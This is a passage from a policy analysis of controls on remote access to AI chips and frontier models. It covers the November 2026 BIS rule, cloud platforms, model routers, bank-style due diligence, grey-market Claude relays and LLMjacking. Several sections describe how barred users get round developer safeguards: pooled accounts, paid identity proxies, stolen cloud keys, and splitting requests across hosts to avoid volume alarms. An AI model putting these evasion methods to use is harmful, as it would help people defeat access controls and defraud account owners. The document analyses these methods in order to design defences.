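California came close to imposing a similar duty regardless of the customer's nationality. Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have required operators of very large computing clusters to vet customers who used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill. The operator would have had to establish the customer's identity and business purpose and assess whether the customer meant to train such a model. It would also have had to keep records of the customer's access for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's work promptly.

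The bill's duty on cluster operators applied only to clusters that could perform at least 10^20 operations a second. At the speed used above, that is 100,000 H100s, so the provider in the example could have rented out all 35,000 of its chips without being covered. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected mainly to regulating models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them, and did not single out the duty on cluster operators. The California law that took effect in 2026 does not include that duty.

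Export controls covered sales of advanced chips but not rentals. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the company is elsewhere, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. But the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had concluded in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese-owned company in Malaysia therefore needed an export licence to buy chips but could rent the same chips from a local data centre without one.

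BIS dealt with part of this through conditions on chip sales. In January, a rule in the Federal Register (2026) set terms for selling certain chips to China and Macau. The final recipient had to use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised users from accessing the chips remotely, and the applicant had to list remote users in several countries. According to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), published in February, the government expected data centres to carry out due diligence in exchange for access to controlled technology.

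On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The 2018 Export Control Reform Act lets the government control exports of goods, software and technology, and the bill would also let it control remote access to them. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee. In November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule under the 2018 Act without waiting for the Senate.

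### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. The BIS press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. ("Super intelligence" is the government's term for AI under a recent executive order.) Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that BIS issued the rule without prior public comment. The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

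Under the rule, anyone who exports advanced chips, or passes them on abroad, needs a licence if they know the chips will be used in a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Iran or North Korea.

A data centre's owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, also needs a licence if the data centre takes on such customers after receiving its chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that this applies even to someone who had no part in the original sale. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they may face restrictions on future chip supplies.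 BIS will judge applications case by case.

In American export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and the government can infer that awareness from a deliberate failure to find out. A seller or data centre therefore can't avoid the rule by not asking questions.

The threshold for what counts as significant is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), according to both Morrison Foerster and Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026). A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold is therefore equivalent to about 760 H100s, or fewer of a newer, faster chip.

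This is far stricter than a threshold of 10^26 operations. At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform that many. The 10^26 threshold would have missed DeepSeek's V3 model. DeepSeek reported training V3 with about 2.8 million chip-hours on a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, and 760 chips could supply those hours in five months.

The new rule also measures capacity at one time, while the earlier proposals measured a total that built up over months. A customer that rents 5,000 chips from one provider and moves to the same number at another halfway through training gains nothing, because both arrangements are over the limit from the first day. The customer can still stay under the limit by renting 700 chips from each of several unconnected providers, since no provider can add up what the customer rents from its competitors. BIS limits such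 splitting by counting "linked" data centres together, which are sites whose networks let them share work as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether the rule would combine them, and whether to separate the chips that serve customers from the listed countries. An operator might reorganise in this way to stay below the limit.

The rule depends on where a customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. If a Malaysian company rents 2,000 chips and a Shenzhen-based group owns it through a Singapore company, the group is the ultimate parent and the data centre needs a licence.

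If four Chinese investors each held 20% of the Malaysian company instead, it might have no Chinese parent, because none of them would control it alone. The data centre would still have to look into their stakes, because the rule requires data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence on their customers", including on "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in the listed countries.

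BIS had given similar guidance about chip sales in May 2026. Holland & Knight (2026) advised exporters and resellers to investigate each customer's corporate structure and headquarters, and an analysis on Mondaq recommended doing so before shipment. A customer's nationality isn't always obvious. Stan calls Megaspeed, a buyer of Nvidia chips that American officials are investigating, a Singapore company, while Johnson calls it Chinese.

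A separate BIS rule from September 2025 extended restrictions on companies on American blacklists to businesses they owned 50% or more. It also created "an affirmative duty to determine the ownership" of the other parties to a transaction, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adopts 50% 'Affiliates' Rule Across Entity List*. BIS suspended the rule that November and has extended the suspension until 10 January 2027, as it announced in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Data centres must trace ownership to apply the new rule, although the more general duty to do so is on hold.

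**What data centres must check.** To apply these tests, a data centre operator has to identify who owns each large customer, up to the ultimate parent, and work out the total capacity that the data centre and any linked sites provide to companies from the listed countries. It also has to repeat the checks, because a customer's ownership can change.

The rule covers "direct or indirect" access, so the data centre must also ask whether a customer rents the chips on to others. If a cloud start-up in Jakarta leases 1,000 chips and rents them all to a company in Beijing, that company is a nested customer of the data centre, and the data centre's licence depends on it. The 2024 proposal would have let the cloud company rely on a reseller's identification programme, but the November rule gives a data centre a strong reason to ask the reseller for its customers' names.

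The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or videos to show people. Whether a customer's work qualifies is harder to check than ownership. A customer might rent 3,000 chips for a shopping site's recommendations and use some of them at night to train a language model. Since the data centre normally can't inspect the work, it would have to rely on the customer's word, on measurements that might not distinguish the two uses, or on a contractual right to inspect.

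The rule's other main part requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries. Chips for companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if someone files the required reports, which Stan says are monthly.

A legal challenge could weaken the rule. The 2018 Act authorises BIS to regulate exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. The rule fits this authority most easily when someone is about to ship chips to a data centre that will serve Chinese companies. It fits less easily when the data centre has owned the chips for years and signs a new customer, since the chips neither move nor change owner. BIS treats the new use as a transfer, but after FinCEN's defeat in *Flowers*, a data centre might well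 challenge that reading. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clearer authority.

The legality of past rentals is also open to dispute. Wiley writes that export controls did not bar data centres from providing such access before the rule. But BIS makes claims in the rule about the legality of earlier arrangements with companies from the listed countries, and Morrison Foerster calls those claims "significant but contestable". If an operator relied on the 2009 opinion, its customer records may now be evidence against it.

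The rule also seems not to cover chips that stay in the United States. It refers to data centres "wherever located", but it applies to exports and foreign transfers, and BIS describes its purpose as controlling computing power in foreign data centres. The 2024 proposal, by contrast, would cover American cloud companies and their foreign resellers but not independent foreign clouds. Because that proposal has not been finalised, a foreign customer renting chips in Virginia may face fewer questions than if it rented them in Malaysia.

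### Confidentiality and cost

Developers keep the timing and size of their training runs secret. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out chips and build AI models, so if they had to monitor customers' workloads, they could learn when a competitor was about to finish a large model. A law can reduce this risk by requiring providers to report only totals, and only to the government, and by barring their AI staff from seeing those totals. The November rule mostly requires checks on who owns the customer, which reveal much less about the customer's work, although the exemption for recommender systems gives data centres a reason to look more closely.

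The cost to small providers depends largely on the threshold. A company with 500 H100s and no linked sites cannot reach 12,000,000 TPP, so it doesn't have to trace ownership for that purpose. The 2024 proposal would have required the same company to run a full identification programme. Thresholds also limit de-risking, since a provider has less reason to turn away a student who wants eight chips than a start-up that wants 2,000 and has a Singapore holding company.

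The licence requirement for the five countries is harder on small firms. A Malaysian cloud company generally needs a licence for its advanced chips, while an American competitor operating in Malaysia is exempt if it files the required reports. The exemption may be sensible, because the American government can inspect and punish American companies more easily. But the exemption also gives those companies a commercial advantage in some of the markets where local providers are trying to grow.

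### Foreign clouds and small jobs

A rule that covers only American cloud companies gives their customers a reason to switch to foreign ones. The November rule is better designed in this respect, because it applies to the use of covered American chips wherever the cloud company is based. A Thai company's data centre in Thailand needs a licence if it uses these chips to provide enough computing power to a Chinese customer. Commerce has also threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion.

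Chinese developers can still turn to smuggled chips, data centres that conceal their customers, and clouds that use Chinese-made chips. BIS can't inspect every data centre abroad, so it depends partly on foreign governments and on sellers, who don't want to lose large customers. The rule is only a few weeks old, so no one has yet measured how much demand it shifts to these other sources. A well-funded Chinese developer can probably find some of the computing power it needs elsewhere, but perhaps at a higher price or on slower chips.

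A more basic limit is that running a model takes much less computing power than training it. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token of text, and running the model takes about two. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, generating a billion tokens, enough to fill several thousand books, takes about 2 × 10^20 operations, or 0.0002% of the 10^26 threshold. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack may need far less text.

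Someone could download an open-weight model and run it on one rented server with eight H100s. That server has about 1% of the capacity that counts as significant under the November rule, and it would look to the provider like thousands of other small rentals. Checking everyone who rents a single server would bring back the costs of the 2024 proposal, and the provider still wouldn't know what the model was doing. Only very large deployments, such as a service with millions of users, need enough chips to stand out.

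Distillation can also stay below the thresholds. Suppose one company fine-tuned a model on everything that the three campaigns obtained from Claude, at most about 400 billion tokens. If the model used 37 billion parameters per token, as DeepSeek's V3 does, the training would take 6 × 37 billion × 400 billion operations, or about 9 × 10^22, which is less than a thousandth of 10^26. A hundred H100s could finish it in under a month, and the company that rented them out would not have to report it under any of these thresholds.

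## Cloud platforms and routers that serve other companies' models

A cloud company that only rents out chips usually can't see what its customers do with them. If the same company runs a model and sells customers the outputs, it is a managed model platform. Every request then passes through its machines, so it can check most of what the model's developer could check on its own API.

### What a managed model platform can see

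When someone uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, the request goes to AWS. CNAS concludes that AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure have near-total visibility of all four kinds of signal for the models they host, while the model's developer may have little or none.

A platform may see a signal without checking it. AWS's Customer Agreement requires a valid email address and a valid form of payment for an account, but neither proves who the customer is. In June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock*, Claude Opus 4.8 was open to every Bedrock customer, and only Mythos Preview required an invitation.

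AWS also has less reason than Anthropic to look for distillation. CNAS points out that a cloud company's strategy doesn't depend on any one model staying ahead, and that these platforms offer open-weight models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, the companies Anthropic accused of copying Claude. If one of their models caught up with Claude, Anthropic would lose customers, but AWS could sell either model. Even a platform that wants to act may struggle to assemble the evidence, because its security, trust-and-safety and sales teams may each hold part of it.

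### What AWS promises about privacy

In August 2026 AWS advertised Bedrock with the promise that inputs and outputs are "never shared with model providers". AWS is more careful in its technical documentation, writing on its data-retention page that Bedrock "does not share your content with model providers today".

The word "today" matters because AWS had required such sharing for Fable 5 only two months before that advertisement. In its launch announcement, quoted in the online discussion *AWS Bedrock to require sharing data with Anthropic for Mythos*, AWS explained that keeping data for 30 days would let Anthropic detect patterns of misuse that a single exchange doesn't reveal.

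The promise is currently accurate, but AWS itself still keeps some of the text. It automatically scans all the traffic it stores for Fable 5 and 5.1, and its staff may review what the scan flags. For OpenAI's models, apart from the open-weight ones, AWS keeps only flagged traffic. Enterprise customers who are exempt from storage for the Fable models lose that exemption after 31 December 2026. If a customer forbids storage in its account settings, Bedrock rejects its requests to these models.

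AWS's privacy promise also does not cover information other than content. Its Service Terms allow it to tell a developer about a customer's use of the developer's model, as long as it leaves out the customer's content. Cohere, a Canadian developer, tells customers of such platforms that it may receive usage data, including how much they use its models. AWS could therefore probably tell Anthropic, without breaking its promise, that one account had sent two million requests in a week. A law that required platforms to report suspicious accounts and volumes would conflict with that promise much less than one that required them to hand over text.

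Anthropic also sells Claude through AWS in a second way, called Claude Platform on AWS. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* explains that Anthropic operates this service itself and processes the data outside AWS's systems. Customers still log in with their AWS credentials and, as AWS advertises, pay through their AWS bill. AWS's documentation compares the two routes:

| | Claude on Amazon Bedrock | Claude Platform on AWS |
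|---|---|---|
| Who operates the service | AWS | Anthropic |
| Who sends the bill | AWS | AWS |
| Who sets usage limits | AWS | Anthropic |
| Who processes the data | AWS | Anthropic and AWS |

A customer with one AWS login can thus be visible to Anthropic on one route and almost invisible on the other. A law that placed the duty on whichever company bills the customer would treat the two routes alike, although AWS operates only one of them. It would make more sense to require the company that operates the model to monitor requests, and to let it obtain identity records from the one that bills the customer.

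### How a developer's rules reach the platform's customers

Anthropic is legally the seller of Claude on Bedrock, although AWS sends the invoice. Every customer accepts a contract with Anthropic by using the model, and AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* reproduces that contract. AWS itself sells Alibaba's Qwen models, under the licences that Alibaba published with the open weights.

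Like Anthropic's direct terms, the Bedrock contract requires customers to help verify their identity, and it applies the usage policy and the list of supported regions to customers' own users. Because the contract incorporates the policy and the list by reference, Anthropic can change a country ban without renegotiating with each customer, and its ownership ban also applies on Bedrock.

Customers may build Claude into products for their own users, but they may resell the service only "as expressly approved by Anthropic". An approved reseller remains responsible for everything that happens under its account, and its users must follow the same policies. If Anthropic reasonably believes that one of those users has broken the policies, it can suspend the reseller. The contract doesn't specify how a reseller should find out who owns its customers, so one that asks only for an email address could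 breach the ownership ban without knowing it.

The contract gives Anthropic the right to enforce its rules, but Anthropic can't read the requests sent by this route. AWS can read them but isn't a party to the contract. Twelve Labs, which makes models that analyse video, explicitly sets out the same division in its own Bedrock agreement. It can require AWS to suspend a customer who breaks its rules, but it has no access to the customer's inputs or outputs, and AWS has no obligations under the agreement.

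AWS fills some of this gap through its own contract with the customer. It makes customers accept the developer's terms, and it may scan for harmful content that breaks them. Its AI policy (AWS, 2025) also forbids customers to let others use third-party models for purposes such as deception or unlawful tracking. These terms allow AWS to act but don't require it to. Scanning also does little to enforce a country ban. AWS would have to check who owns its customers, and the developer's contract with those customers doesn't require AWS to do that.

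### Model routers

A router such as OpenRouter, Eden AI or ShareAI adds another firm between the customer and the model. Routers have ordinary commercial uses. They let an app builder write its software once and use dozens of models, send each request to the cheapest suitable one, and keep its app running when a host goes down.

OpenRouter normally forwards the builder's requests under its own credentials, so the host can't tell which builder sent them.

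One important exception is traffic sent with a customer's own API keys. OpenRouter's *Enterprise Access Agreement* (2026) lets customers supply keys that they obtain directly from a developer or a cloud platform. The host can then tell whose account it is serving, even though the request arrives through OpenRouter, and can check that customer like any other direct customer.

**Splitting requests between hosts.** Suppose one customer of a router sends 60,000 nearly identical prompts to Claude in a day, and the router divides them equally between Anthropic, AWS and Google Cloud. Only the router can see that a single customer sent them all. Each host receives 20,000 of them through the same account as 2 million requests from the router's other customers, so the suspicious prompts make up about 1% of that account's traffic. An alarm for unusual volume would be useless, because the router's volume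 is always enormous. A host that compared the text of the prompts might notice the repetition, but closing the account would also cut off the customers who sent the other 99%.

**Identity data.** The router doesn't necessarily know who that customer is. The data listed in OpenRouter's 2025 privacy policy did not include identity documents or company registration numbers. OpenRouter revised the policy in July 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms. OpenRouter presumably knows its enterprise customers better, since they sign an order form and commit to a minimum annual spend. Its enterprise agreement forbids customers to use a false identity or open several accounts to get round limits, but these bans are only useful if someone checks for violations.

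OpenRouter could learn more from the requests it routes than it does now. It already runs a model that sorts prompts by topic for its public rankings, without linking them to an account. A similar model could flag requests for help with malware. The main obstacle is commercial rather than technical, because to act on a flag, OpenRouter would have to link it to a customer and give up some of the privacy it now offers.

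A router earns money by processing requests, and the harm from a bad customer falls mostly on other people. According to CNAS, OpenRouter offers a setting that restricts requests to models whose developers permit distillation. But the customer has to turn it on, so it helps honest companies follow the rules and doesn't stop anyone who wants to copy Claude.

CNAS also observes that routers depend on continued access to American models, which gives them a reason to cooperate. A developer could threaten to withdraw its models, but it would then lose the router's honest customers too. OpenRouter's agreement allows a narrower response. If a provider reports a violation, OpenRouter may suspend that customer's access to the provider's model. This requires the provider to notice the violation and OpenRouter to identify the customer responsible.

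A customer suspended in this way has to resolve the matter with the provider, which may never have heard of it unless the customer used its own key. An honest app builder could spend weeks going back and forth between the intermediary and the provider.

A router that refuses a customer one model can often sell them another. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, reports that Chinese companies made the four most-used models on OpenRouter in one week in June. Fable 5 cost $50 per million tokens of output, about 14 times as much as DeepSeek's V4 Pro at $3.48. A duty that applied only to the most capable closed models would therefore let a router keep many of the customers it had to refuse. The router would still earn less from those who switched to a cheaper model if its income depended on how much they spent.

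### Routing software that customers run themselves

A company can also route requests itself with LiteLLM, an open-source program that does much the same job as OpenRouter but runs on the company's own machines. CNAS calls the attribution problem "absolute" in this case, because the user controls the software and no third party holds records that could identify them.

That description is too strong for most users. CNAS itself acknowledges that such software doesn't automatically hide who is sending a request or where it comes from. If a company runs LiteLLM with its own accounts at Anthropic, OpenAI and AWS, each provider has the company as a direct customer, though none can see the requests it sends to the others. Providers can't identify the company if it uses somebody else's credentials or sends its traffic through an unauthorised relay, with or without LiteLLM.

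A duty on the software's developers would achieve very little, because they don't see the requests and anyone can install another copy of the code. The duty has to stay with the companies that issue the keys and run the models.

A company that installs LiteLLM for its own programmers is an ordinary customer, but it becomes an intermediary, acting as a router, if it charges other firms to send requests through its accounts. A legal definition should therefore depend on whether a company forwards requests for others, regardless of the software it uses.

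### What one bank must check about another

Banks have long dealt with nested customers. A small Kenyan bank with no branch in the United States may open an account with a large American bank. When one of the Kenyan bank's customers pays a supplier in dollars, the American bank moves the money for someone it has never dealt with directly. This is called correspondent banking, with the American bank as the correspondent and the Kenyan bank as the respondent.

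Under FATF's *Guidance on correspondent banking services* (2016), a correspondent bank must identify the respondent bank and its beneficial owners. It must also find out what kinds of customers will use the account, in which countries, and how much money they are likely to move. It must consider the respondent's reputation, how well the authorities supervise the respondent, and whether the respondent has been under investigation. The correspondent must also assess the respondent's anti-money-laundering controls and confirm that they are subject to independent audit, visiting in person if the risk is high enough. Its senior managers must approve each new cross-border relationship.

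A correspondent bank doesn't have to carry out due diligence on each of the respondent bank's customers. FATF stressed this because many banks thought they had to "know their customer's customer", and the confusion had contributed to de-risking.

The correspondent bank does have to monitor the account. If a payment looks unusual, it asks the respondent bank about that payment and, if necessary, about the customer behind it. It might ask how long the person has been a customer, who owns their company, where the money came from and whether the payment fits their past behaviour. The correspondent usually asks after the payment has gone through.

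Stricter rules apply to correspondent accounts that the respondent's customers can use directly, for example by writing cheques. FATF calls these payable-through accounts. The correspondent must be able to identify the people who use such an account, and must satisfy itself that the respondent has checked them and can supply their details on request.

Sometimes the respondent's customers are banks with their own customers. The respondent must disclose these relationships, and the correspondent must look for any the respondent has not disclosed.

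### Whether the same rule suits routers

If the rule were applied to AI, AWS or Anthropic would be the correspondent and the router would be the respondent. AWS or Anthropic would check who owns the router, which countries it serves and how it screens its customers, and would ask about particular accounts when it saw suspicious requests. It wouldn't have to examine every app builder that uses the router. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal for foreign cloud resellers had a similar structure.

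This division of work makes sense because there are far fewer routers than router customers. Examining ten routers closely would cost a host less than verifying 100,000 app builders, which the routers are better placed to do. The host could also demand that a router suspend one bad customer's account, so it would no longer have to choose between tolerating that customer and cutting off the whole router.

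The comparison is weaker in four respects:

1. Banks have supervisors. A correspondent can consider how well the Kenyan authorities inspect the respondent, but no comparable agency inspects a router's customer checks. A host would have to rely on the router's own account or on a private auditor, with no agreed standard for the audit.
2. International payments are supposed to carry the names of the payer and the recipient, so a correspondent can compare them with a sanctions list. A request from a router normally arrives without its customer's name.
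3. The router may be unable to answer the host's questions. It probably knows when an account opened and how much it has spent. Unless it starts collecting more, it may not know who owns the account holder or what the requests are for, and by default it hasn't kept the text.
4. Questions after the event are less useful, because a host can't take back an answer.

The stricter rule for payable-through accounts deals with some of these problems. A router formally resembles an ordinary respondent, because its customers send instructions to the router and never use its account with the host directly. But software forwards their prompts within a fraction of a second, so they have almost as much control as if they held the account themselves. It would therefore be reasonable to require a router to verify customers before they can use restricted models, and to give the host a customer's details when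 the host asks about a specific request. For serious misuse, the router should have to reply within hours or suspend the customer's account until it can. Supplying details only on request would reveal much less about honest users than attaching a name to every prompt.

The disclosure rules carry over more easily. An app builder that puts Claude into a product is an ordinary customer of a router. A company that resells the router's service is another router, and the host needs to know about it. OpenRouter's enterprise agreement already makes this distinction by letting customers serve their own users but forbidding resale.

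FATF also forbids correspondents to deal with shell banks, which have no physical presence in the country that licensed them and don't belong to a supervised group. A host could likewise refuse any router whose operator it can't identify. CNAS makes a similar proposal, under which the US government would blacklist foreign routers that have carried distillation traffic and lack adequate KYC controls. Hosts would also examine new firms more closely if they share staff, infrastructure or payment channels with a blacklisted one.

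### Whether the duty would entrench the largest platforms

Opponents can argue that these duties would help Amazon, Google and Microsoft at the expense of small routers. Compliance has fixed costs. If an annual audit and the staff to answer hosts' questions cost $400,000, that would be 10% of revenue for a router that takes in $4 million a year, but 0.01% for a platform that takes in $4 billion.

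A duty to inspect routers would also give the large platforms power over their competitors. AWS sells many models through one account, as routers do, so it would have to examine the business of firms it competes with. Routers make it easy for customers to switch to a cheaper model or host, so the market would probably be less competitive without them.

Banking gives this objection some support. According to FATF, banks ended correspondent relationships for several reasons, including fear of penalties, the cost of compliance and low profits, which were the only reason in some cases. FATF warned that this could push payments into less regulated or unregulated channels. If hosts dropped small routers, some of the routers' customers would turn to unauthorised relays that do no checks.

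Whether hosts dropped small routers would depend on what the law punished. Suppose a host makes $20,000 a year from a small router. If it faces a 1% chance each year of a $5 million penalty for something the router's customers do, the expected penalty is $50,000 and it should drop the router. If the law penalises the host only for failing to check the router properly, and the chance of a penalty falls to 0.1%, the expected penalty is $5,000 and the router is worth keeping. But even a clear rule may not stop hosts from dropping routers. FATF had to explain repeatedly between 2014 and 2016 that banks could manage money laundering risks without abandoning whole groups of customers.

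It would be better to limit the duty by model than to exempt small routers altogether, which would repeat the mistake of the American real-estate exemption. A router that offered only open-weight models would not have to check its customers, since anyone can download those models. One that wanted to sell Fable 5 would need an audit, which every host could accept in place of its own inspection. The auditor could see the router's customer list without showing it to AWS. The audit would still cost a small router proportionately more than a large one, but the router would pay for it only once a year, and only if it chose to sell restricted models.

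## Unauthorised resellers and stolen accounts

A router will submit to an audit if it wants to keep selling Claude under its own name, but an unauthorised relay has no such incentive. Its business is serving people the developer refuses, so a law requiring it to check its customers would in effect require it to close. However, the relay depends on lawful companies for its accounts, payment cards, servers and shop pages, and some of them could notice what it is doing.

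### Who supplies what

Unauthorised resellers do little to hide their business. Six of the roughly 30 tenants in one Beijing office building sell Chinese customers access to Claude, according to an occupant cited in The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. Such resellers advertise on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram and take payment in yuan over WeChat or Alipay, as Dagher, Xiao and Feldman (2026) report in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*.

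*An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) describes four layers in the relay market. Merchants sell accounts and payment cards to pools, which combine dozens or hundreds of accounts behind a single connection. Relays sell access to a pool under their own brand, and their customers are the fourth layer. Many operators run both a pool and a relay.

The merchants open accounts in bulk to collect the free credit that AI companies give new customers, or to claim discounts meant for students and businesses. Some use stolen cards, and others sell virtual cards that pass American and European billing checks. The AI company has the best chance of noticing, because it can see hundreds of new accounts that use up their free credit and never pay. It can also stop this without a new law by giving credit only to customers who have passed a check.

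Resellers can get the phone numbers or identity documents they need to open accounts from other suppliers. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, which summarises an investigation by the publication ChinaTalk, lists services that supply phone numbers for sign-up and brokers who create false credentials. It adds that parts of the network exploit people who provide biometric data. A live selfie is a weak defence if a real person was paid to take it. A company that runs identity checks for several AI developers might notice the same face or document under different names, but only if its contracts and privacy law let it compare records across clients.

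The relay then needs a server. A hosting company sees a small machine exchanging encrypted data with an AI company, as thousands of ordinary apps do, so it has little evidence of a relay unless someone sends it a list of suspect addresses. Relay operators can download the software free. Most of the relays in that survey use two programs, which Lenhard considers neutral tools that many companies run to share their own accounts among staff. A ban on such programs would fail for the same reason as a ban on LiteLLM.

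Some suppliers openly finance relay software. The page for one popular relay program lists 26 commercial sponsors, according to Markovic (2026) in Help Net Security. Fifteen of them sell model access through relays, two sell AI accounts, and seven sell residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from somebody's home.

| Layer | Gap it uses | Lawful firm that could notice |
|---|---|---|
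| Account merchants | Cheap sign-up, free credit, discounts | The developer or cloud platform; the card issuer |
| Identity brokers | Checks that a paid or invented person can pass | The identity-checking company |
| Key thieves | Exposed keys and accounts without spending limits | The cloud platform; the key's owner |
| Pools and relays | Hosting with little customer screening | The developer; the hosting company, if warned |
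| Shopfronts | Marketplaces that don't screen for these sales | The marketplace; the payment company |

The marketplaces and payment companies could find the sellers most easily, since a relay has to advertise to attract customers. But they have the least reason to look, because a sale that breaks Anthropic's terms doesn't necessarily break Chinese law, and American regulators have little power over a yuan payment between two people in China.

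### Why the prices are so low

Lenhard compared prices at 49 relays with the developers' official prices. The cheapest relay had a median discount of 97.8%, and the tenth cheapest charged 94.1% less than the list price. One package offered $3,333 worth of Anthropic usage for 425 yuan, or about $60.

Discounts of this size could come from theft or from shared subscriptions. Developers charge business customers by the amount of text processed and charge many individuals a flat monthly fee. Suppose a $200 subscription allows usage that would cost $4,000 at business rates, and a relay shares it among 20 customers who pay $15 each. The relay takes in $300, and each customer gets $200 worth of usage for $15, a discount of 92.5%. The relay has broken the developer's terms without using a stolen card or key.

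Identity checks would do little to stop unauthorised resale, because a reseller needs only one real person with a genuine subscription. The developer could instead limit how much one subscription can process, or how many places it can be used from at once. Either limit would annoy some heavy users, but they would not have to provide identity documents.

### What the counts measure

The largest published count of relays comes from Team Cymru, a security company that studies internet traffic. Markovic reports that the company confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning and later raised the total to more than 80,000. The relays were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting provider had more than about 11% of them.

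The higher figure may reflect a longer search as well as a growing market. It also counts servers, and one operator may run many. Still, if the most heavily used host removed all its relays, almost nine in ten relays would remain. A duty on hosting companies would therefore have to apply to hundreds of them in many countries to have much effect.

Some of the hosts are in the United States. Team Cymru examined 304 relays there and found that more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong had connected to them. Over eight days in late August, those addresses uploaded about 14 terabytes and downloaded more than 7 terabytes. The Commerce Department's unfinished 2024 proposal would have made American hosts identify foreign customers who rented such servers, but a relay operator who rented them through an American front man would have been harder to catch.

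Team Cymru could see where data went but couldn't read it. Seventeen relays sent about 81 gigabytes directly to Anthropic's API and received about 1.4 gigabytes back, a ratio of 58 to 1. The researchers thought this pattern could be consistent with automated, large-scale querying but could not tell whether it was distillation.

The ratio fits ordinary programming at least as well. A coding assistant may send whole files and the conversation so far with every request, and receive only a few lines. Someone collecting answers to train a model would more often send short questions and want long replies. The main exception is a company that uses Claude to grade its own model's work, which also means sending a lot and receiving little. The amounts were also small. At four characters per token, 1.4 gigabytes of plain text is about 350 million tokens, while Lambert's estimate for the three campaigns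 that Anthropic detected starts at 150 billion tokens.

CNAS found that the leading reseller of Claude's API on Chinese shopping platforms had made more than 50,000 sales. Its internet scan also found relay software unusually concentrated in Hong Kong and Singapore, although scanning for the software also picks up companies that use it lawfully. One relay operator claims Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as clients, but this may just be advertising. The same operator lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary expenses, so it expects to lose accounts and sets its prices accordingly.

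These counts show that a barred user in China can easily find a seller, but they don't measure how many people use relays or how much relay traffic is used for distillation.

### Stolen keys

Some relays get part of their supply by stealing access to companies' accounts. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) uses "LLMJacking" to mean breaking into a company's cloud account to run AI models at the company's expense. Thieves find keys that programmers have left in public code, trick staff into handing over login tokens, or take over an open session. Sugue's *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (2026) reports several incidents in which they switched on AI services that the victim had never used.

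Google found that some companies had incurred more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in one day. One reseller made over 500,000 requests in less than eight hours and left its victim with almost $1 million in costs. It advertised unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month. Techzine's *First large scale llmjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes another marketplace that sold stolen access at 40% to 60% below the official price.

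These are extreme cases. Duggan (2026) points out in *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking* that Google doesn't report the number of incidents or victims, or the total losses, so nobody can calculate an average loss. Google also sells the security services that victims need, so it has some interest in publicising the worst examples.

A know-your-customer check is useless against a stolen account, because the account belongs to a real company that would pass it. Monitoring is much more promising. If a retailer's account has never used an AI model and suddenly sends half a million requests in a working day, the cloud platform can tell that something is wrong without reading them. It could pause the account until someone at the retailer confirms the use. A default spending limit would contain the damage even if nobody noticed the theft.

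Whether platforms do this depends partly on who pays. American law generally limits what a cardholder owes for unauthorised credit-card charges to $50, so card companies bear most of the loss and have good reason to detect fraud. A company whose cloud key has been stolen has no similar protection in law, so it depends largely on its contract and the platform's goodwill. A law could make the platform bear any charges above a limit set by the customer. Platforms would then have to enforce the limits, which would put almost no burden on honest users, unlike a duty to find out who owns each customer.

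Stolen access also helps people attack others. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, reports that Google expects the resale market to grow, with some criminals continuing to break in and others selling what is stolen. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, told Sugue that securing these accounts would also protect other people from "a deluge of cheap, autonomous attacks". Some attackers could switch to an open-weight model if resold access disappeared, which limits this protection.

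### What the buyer gets

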